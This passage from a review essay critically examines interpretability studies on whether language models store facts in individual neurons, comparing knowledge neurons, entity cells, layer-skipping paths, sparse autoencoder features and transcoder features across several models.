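
The increase is hard to reconcile with Dai's score, since zeroing any one neuron with a positive score should lower the answer's probability. Zeroing 20 such neurons together could still raise it. For example, two neurons might have opposite side effects that cancel out, so that removing one lowers the probability but removing both does not. It would be surprising if this happened in 17 of 20 prompts. A simpler explanation is that Balogh ranked neurons by the absolute value of their scores, which would put neurons that lower the answer's probability on the list. He doesn't state which ranking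 he used.

He also does not report using the paraphrase filter included in *knowledge neurons*, an open-source implementation of Dai's method that also covers GPT-2. This omission probably matters less for the recurring neurons, because a neuron that scores highly for almost every fact would probably score highly for most paraphrases of any one fact, and so pass the filter.

The overlap between facts is a more serious obstacle to applying Balogh's conclusion to BERT. If eight neurons each rank in the top 20 for at least 16 of 20 prompts, two prompts share at least five of their top 20 neurons on average. In BERT, two facts with different relations shared an average of only 0.09 of their roughly four neurons. The difference could come from the models or from the procedures, since Balogh scored one layer and kept a longer list.

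Balogh leaves open whether his conclusion holds for BERT. His single-author study focuses on the last layer of a small model, and he found no comparable structure in the other 11 layers. Facts are also unlikely to be stored in the last layer if the staged account is right. His results make it plausible that a neuron can have a high attribution score without storing anything, but they are weak evidence that this is true of Dai's neurons.

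### How many layers a fact needs

If recall is a process, researchers should be able to find out which steps it needs. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) did this for whole layers in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, using 2,000 facts in each of two models.

One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first found the earliest layer at which they could freeze the representation of the name and still get "German". They then tried to skip earlier layers by passing the name's representation around them and giving those layers activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. They continued until they had a path of layers that was enough to produce the answer. A second search allowed paths that end later in the model.

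| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

Most facts needed several layers in both models, but paths with gaps were typical only in Qwen3. The end of the path was often not enough by itself. When Hochman and colleagues kept only the final representation of the name and replaced the earlier ones, LLaMA no longer produced the answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen3 in 56.1%.

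The second paths make ablation results harder to interpret. If a model can switch to a backup, zeroing the part that normally supplies a fact may do little damage. Small effects, such as the 5.2% in BERT, therefore don't prove that a part is unimportant. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether models normally use the second paths or use them only when someone interferes with the first.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts in a distributed way, across several layers. Their experiment doesn't establish this, for the same reason that Dai's critics give. A layer that doesn't store the fact may still be necessary because it joins "Angela" to "Merkel", or because it converts the result into a form that later layers can use. Their definition of a path allows for such roles. They also tested whole layers, so their results don't show whether one neuron or thousands do the necessary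 work within each layer.

### Neurons that identify an entity

The strongest recent case for single neurons is about recognising a subject, an early step in recalling a fact. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that each identify one entity, such as Barack Obama or Paris. They call these entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one person.

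They gave language models phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They standardised each activation against its usual range on general prompts, which gives a value $z$, and scored each neuron by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}.$$

A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly, and about equally, to different phrases about the same entity. The top-scoring neuron for each of 200 well-known entities became the candidate for that entity. The score doesn't include the neuron's effect on the model's answers, so the later tests depend less on the selection rule than Dai's suppression test did.

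In Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 99% of the candidate neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. Yona and colleagues tested the candidates by multiplying their activations by a negative number. When they multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3, a measure of the model's recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this test of selective amnesia. Multiplying by a negative number is a harsher test than zeroing because it reverses the neuron's usual output. This misleading signal could disrupt recall even if the model could recall the fact without the neuron.

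In the second test, Yona and colleagues tried to restore knowledge. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average representation of many entities, and activated one entity's neuron there. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions. They used 109 questions on which the model had succeeded with the real name. Activating the neuron for the entity in the question succeeded on 63.3% of them, compared with 1.8% for another entity's neuron and 1.8% for the average representation alone.

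For each entity, they reported the best of nine injection strengths, which favours the method. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because nine independent attempts with a 1.8% chance each would succeed at least once only about 15% of the time.

The results were much weaker in other model families:

| Model | Neurons that passed the amnesia test, out of 200 | Of these, neurons that passed an injection test |
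|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Yona and colleagues also tested two other Qwen models. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 entities, and 123 neurons passed the amnesia test. Because both versions share the same original trained weights, this shows that the neurons survive further training but not that they arise independently. The evidence from Qwen3-8B was weaker. Such differences between models may help explain why Google DeepMind found no neurons for whole athletes in Pythia 2.8B.

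Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the neurons are not perfectly specific. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid shared a top neuron, as did Troy and Helen of Troy. Yona and colleagues measured activation at the last token of the name, so some neurons may respond partly to a word rather than to the entity. But the Obama neuron remained the top neuron for most misspellings of his name, and the Paris neuron did for the city's name in several scripts.

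These results support the idea that single neurons play a role in recall, but they don't confirm Dai's claim. Unlike Dai's neurons, entity cells are in early layers, act at the entity's name, and help answer different questions about the same entity.

### Access points and stores

The Obama neuron could restore an answer in two ways. Its output might already carry his wife's name, his party and his birthplace, in which case the neuron stores those facts fairly literally. Or it might only mark the entity as Obama, so that later layers can supply the facts. Either way, reversing the neuron's output should cause amnesia about Obama, and activating it artificially should restore the answers.

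Yona and colleagues favour the second possibility and call the neurons "access points" to circuits spread through the model. The staged account and the multi-layer paths in Qwen3 fit this view. So does *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), which reports that facts in Qwen-based models are concentrated more in attention than in feed-forward layers. A neuron could identify Obama while attention supplies many of the facts about him. But none of these studies traced an entity cell's output through the later layers. A more direct test would activate the Obama neuron while holding the later feed-forward layers at their values for another person. If the model still named Obama's wife, those layers could not have supplied her name.

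*Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* distinguishes "value neurons", which contribute directly to a prediction, from "query neurons", which activate the value neurons. Entity cells look more like query neurons, and Dai's neurons more like value neurons. If so, neither kind has to store a whole fact. For example, the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland links a subject to an answer, and that link may depend on the connections between the neurons that respond to Ireland and those that promote "Dublin".

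A single neuron could still store the link if its key responded to Ireland and the capital relation together and its value promoted "Dublin". But a neuron in a top layer might instead respond because earlier layers have already produced the answer, and only reinforce it. One way to tell is to check what the model would predict just before the neuron acts. For a prompt about where astronauts landed in 1969, Balogh found that GPT-2 Small already favoured "moon" before its last feed-forward layer. Dai and colleagues did not report such a check for BERT, so their neurons could be retrieving "Dublin" or reinforcing it after earlier layers had retrieved it.

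## Neurons and learned features tested side by side

If the neuron is the wrong unit for facts, SAE features should do better on the same facts in the same model. Several groups have compared the two since 2024, but their results conflict, partly because they define "neuron" differently.

### Removing features and neurons for the same facts

In the comparison closest to Dai's experiments, features outperformed neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, used the ParaRel facts with two of Google's Gemma-2 models. They located knowledge neurons with a later version of Dai's attribution method and set them to zero. They also ablated SAE features inside the feed-forward layer and in the residual stream before and after it. Ablating the features after the feed-forward layer had the largest effect, cutting the probability of the right answer by about 85%, roughly 1.9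 times the effect of ablating the neurons. Ablating a single such feature cut it by about 60%, three times as much as ablating a single neuron.

Location explains little of the gap between features and neurons. Features in the residual stream might have an unfair advantage over the neurons of one layer, because the stream carries the outputs of all earlier layers. But features inside the feed-forward layer had an effect only about 10% smaller than those in the residual stream.

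Chen and colleagues also selected the two differently, choosing features for being highly active and neurons for their attribution scores. This should have favored the neurons, since attribution roughly measures the effect of ablation, whereas highly active neurons barely affected the answer in Dai's BERT experiments.

Reconstruction error is a more serious problem. One can zero a neuron without changing the rest of the layer, but a feature exists only in the SAE. Chen and colleagues therefore encoded the model's activations, zeroed the chosen features, decoded the result and put it back into the model. This also removed whatever the SAE had failed to capture. They don't describe a control that inserts the reconstruction with no features removed. Their formula for this step also decodes with the transposed encoder matrix, although these SAEs have a separate decoder. If they ran the formula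 as printed, the error would have been larger. An unknown part of the 85% could be damage from reconstruction.

To measure interpretability, they gave a language model the examples that activated a unit most and asked it to predict the unit's activation on other examples. Features scored about four times as high as neurons on average, but each fact involved more neurons than features, and the weaker neurons lowered the neurons' average. When compared individually, the most active features scored about 0.7 and the most active neurons below 0.4, a gap closer to twofold.

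Their erasure experiment avoids reconstruction error because it changes the model's weights. They trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as phone numbers, and then tried to erase those facts.

| | Feature-based edit | Neuron-based edit |
|---|---|---|
| Model no longer gives the private answer | about 80% | about 65% |
| Same, with the question reworded | about 70% | about 25% |
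| Unrelated questions still answered correctly | about 70% | about 20% |

This is better evidence for features than the ablations are. However, the feature-based method made finer edits, zeroing individual weights while the neuron-based method zeroed a neuron's whole output vector. That could account for some of the difference in side effects, but it doesn't obviously explain why the feature-based edit also erased more.

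### A city's country and continent

An earlier experiment measured how much damage reconstruction alone can do. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested whether different units could separate a city's country from its continent. They replaced the values of some units in the residual stream at the city's name with the values those units have for another city. If those units carry only the country, swapping in Tokyo's values should make the model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe.

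They trained a mask to choose which units to swap, using 40 cities that GPT-2 Small knew. The score is the average of two accuracies: how often the country changed as intended, and how often the continent stayed the same. These are the results after layer 1, all in per cent:

| Units | Score | Country changed | Continent kept | Units swapped | City knowledge left after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
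| "Neurons" | 71 | 96 | 46 | 89 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 95 | 51 | 1.5 | 95 |
| Apollo SAE, second version | 59 | 86 | 33 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Apollo SAE, first version | 54 | 84 | 24 | 2.3 | 67 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 49 | 36 | 0.9 | 56 |
| Supervised method | 94 | 94 | 93 | 76 | 100 |

Chaudhary and Geiger concluded that SAEs struggle to match neurons. But their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, not units of a feed-forward layer. No activation function acts on these coordinates one at a time, so there is less reason to expect any of them to represent a single feature.

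The mask swapped 89% of the neurons. Swapping all of them would change the country every time and keep the continent only when both cities were on the same continent. A score of 71 may therefore reflect very little separation between country and continent. The OpenAI SAE did about as well with far fewer units, but it also failed to keep the continent about half the time.

The supervised method, which learned a rotation of the space from examples of the desired answers, shows that the two kinds of information can be separated. None of the SAEs achieved that separation. This is evidence against four early SAEs for a small model, but it isn't evidence that neurons are good units.

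The last column matters for the Gemma-2 results. Reconstruction alone made the model lose 5% of its city knowledge with the best SAE and 33% or more with the others. (The figure of 1% is hard to reconcile with the same SAE's 86% for changing the country.) SAEs for Gemma-2 may be much better, but one can't assume their error is negligible.

### Reading neurons before the output projection

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier circuit-tracing work had also compared SAE features with a poor stand-in for neurons, the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output. Each of these coordinates blends every neuron in the layer, because the layer has already combined its neurons' value vectors in a step called the output projection. Arora and colleagues read the activations before this step, when the neurons are still separate.

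They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They chose a set of units as the circuit, held all other units of that type at their average values, and measured

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the model's average preference for the right verb form over the wrong one. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit working normally, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. In a further check, setting only the circuit's units to their average values removed the preference.

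Reading neurons before the output projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features, so Arora and colleagues also changed the attribution method from integrated gradients to RelP. Integrated gradients takes many passes through the model and can give noisy results in deep networks, while RelP needs only one backward pass.

RelP calculates the gradient in a simplified copy of the model. For each prompt, the copy treats the attention weights, the scaling factors of the normalisation steps and part of the activation function as constants. A neuron's score is the gradient times either its activation or the change in its activation between two contrasting prompts.

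Llama's neurons need one more correction, because each of them multiplies two readings of its input:

$$a_i = s_i\, g_i\, u_i$$

Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the readings, and $s_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $g_i$. RelP holds $s_i$ constant. If $s_i = 1$, $g_i = 3$ and $u_i = 2$, the activation is 6. Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives $3 \times 2$ and $2 \times 3$, which add up to 12, twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradients wherever the model multiplies two readings.

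With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, which is close to the number of SAE features needed. That is a very small share of the model's 458,752 neurons, although the count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units. Attention also kept working normally, so the neurons didn't have to produce the behaviour alone. Results in two Gemma-2 models were similar.

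This removes one argument for preferring SAE features, at least for grammar. Facts could be different, because a language model uses number agreement constantly but may rarely use any particular fact.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also repeated a well-known experiment on facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas and then to the state capital, Austin. Their units were features from a transcoder. Where an SAE rebuilds the activations it is given, a transcoder predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input:

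$$\text{FFN}(x) \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

An encoder computes feature $i$'s activation $f_i(x)$, and the feature writes along its decoder direction $d_i$. As in an SAE, only a few of the many features are active at once. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.

Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. After they excluded 12 neurons that were active on every task, RelP selected 257. From these, they picked by hand 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. The 23 neurons fell into the same six groups as the transcoder features: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

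They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state, as expected if those neurons represent Texas. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer in a way that fitted its label.

The steering results are evidence that the groups do roughly what their labels describe. The match with the transcoder circuit is weaker evidence, because Arora and colleagues already knew the six categories and left 234 of the selected neurons out of the groups. Neither of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group is specific to Dallas. One is described as responding primarily to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. The model could still identify Dallas from a combination of such neurons, as the theory of superposition would predict.

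Changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of 50 questions about state capitals. The neuron seems to represent the relation between a state and its capital, much like the neurons that Dai's facts about capitals had in common. It can't be what links Texas to Austin, since it has the same effect for many states.

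### Transcoder features that match single neurons

If neurons and transcoder features give such similar circuits, some of the features may be neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked this in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if what it detects and what it writes out both closely match those of the same neuron (a cosine similarity above 0.7 for each). They treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two units because the two respond to different input directions.

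Neuron features were usually a small share of a transcoder's features, but they were active far more often than the rest. The table gives their share of all feature activations in six of the transcoders:

| Model | First half of layers | Second half of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (the sparser of two transcoders) | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
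| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 35% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |

The share was above half in the later layers of seven of the 13 transcoders. In the earlier layers it ranged from 10% to 46%. The difference was often clearer in circuits for particular prompts. In Gemma 3 27B, neuron features made up 22% of the circuit's features in the first third of the layers and 70% in the last third.

Neuron features also account for most of a transcoder's ability to reproduce how the layer responds to small changes in its input. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's response and the layer's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the other features reached only about 0.05.

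Shabalin and Piotrowski go further and argue that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the original layer. One reason is that most other features changed when they retrained a transcoder from a different random start, but this result depended on the training method. With one method, 20,400 features reappeared, about 12,600 of them neuron features. With another, 67,000 reappeared, although the transcoder had only about 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 of the features that reappeared therefore matched no single neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain them. This is a large exception because most of the 13 public transcoders use the second method's activation function.

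How interpretable neurons are depends on which activations are examined. In one test, a language model was given ten text excerpts for each of two units and had to match another excerpt to the correct unit. It did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range. This fits the older finding that neurons can look specialised at their strongest activations but respond to other things at weaker ones.

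Neurons did well on broad categories. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with learned features by how well the best single one detected each of 113 properties of text, such as language or sentiment. In Gemma 3 4B, the best neuron beat the best transcoder feature on 70 properties and lost on 18.

Tests on specific phrases gave the opposite result. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers chose the best detector in the first six layers and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase.

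| Model | Transcoder features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.7% | 0.6% |

The Qwen figure came from a special training method, and an ordinary transcoder reached only 2.6%. So transcoders can find features for specific phrases, but not reliably. Combinations of neurons still carried the information, since eight neurons together separated a phrase from similar word sequences almost perfectly. Gurnee found the same pattern in compound words.

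### Early lookup and late answers

For factual recall, these phrases are probably a better guide than the 113 broader properties. To recall what sport Michael Jordan plays, a model must first recognise a particular pair of words, and on the staged account it does much of this in early layers. Single neurons did worst in the phrase test in those layers, and neuron features were less common there in most of the transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski also see their results as consistent with more computation in superposition in early layers. This may be another reason Google DeepMind's search for whole-athlete neurons failed.

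The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B are a counterexample, since nearly all the candidates were in the first six layers. But those neurons were for 200 well-known entities, and as in the toy models, only the most important features may get neurons of their own. A model could have a neuron for Barack Obama and none for most other people. The phrase test doesn't rule this out, because it did not focus on famous names.

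The number of neurons in a model may matter too. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model with far more neurons per layer than Gemma 3 4B. The neurons in its experts passed the phrase test for 20.1% of phrases. This result comes from only one model, but it fits the idea that neurons respond to several things because there are too few of them.

Dai's knowledge neurons were mostly in BERT's top layers, and in newer models neurons often work best as units of analysis in the later layers. This makes it more plausible that individual neurons there have understandable roles, but it doesn't show whether they retrieve facts or only reinforce answers.

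The neuron circuits also support a different claim from Dai's. He found an average of about four neurons per fact, using a strict cutoff and looking only at the position of the answer. The 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit came from a much looser cutoff applied across the whole prompt, for a question that takes two steps to answer. Both counts could be accurate if a few neurons contribute a lot and hundreds contribute a little.

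Arora and colleagues showed that about 200 neurons were enough to preserve subject-verb agreement. They report no such test for the Dallas circuit, and Dai and colleagues didn't check whether BERT could still answer with only its knowledge neurons working normally. A circuit of a few hundred neurons out of several hundred thousand would still be sparse, but it would not show that a fact is located in a handful of neurons.
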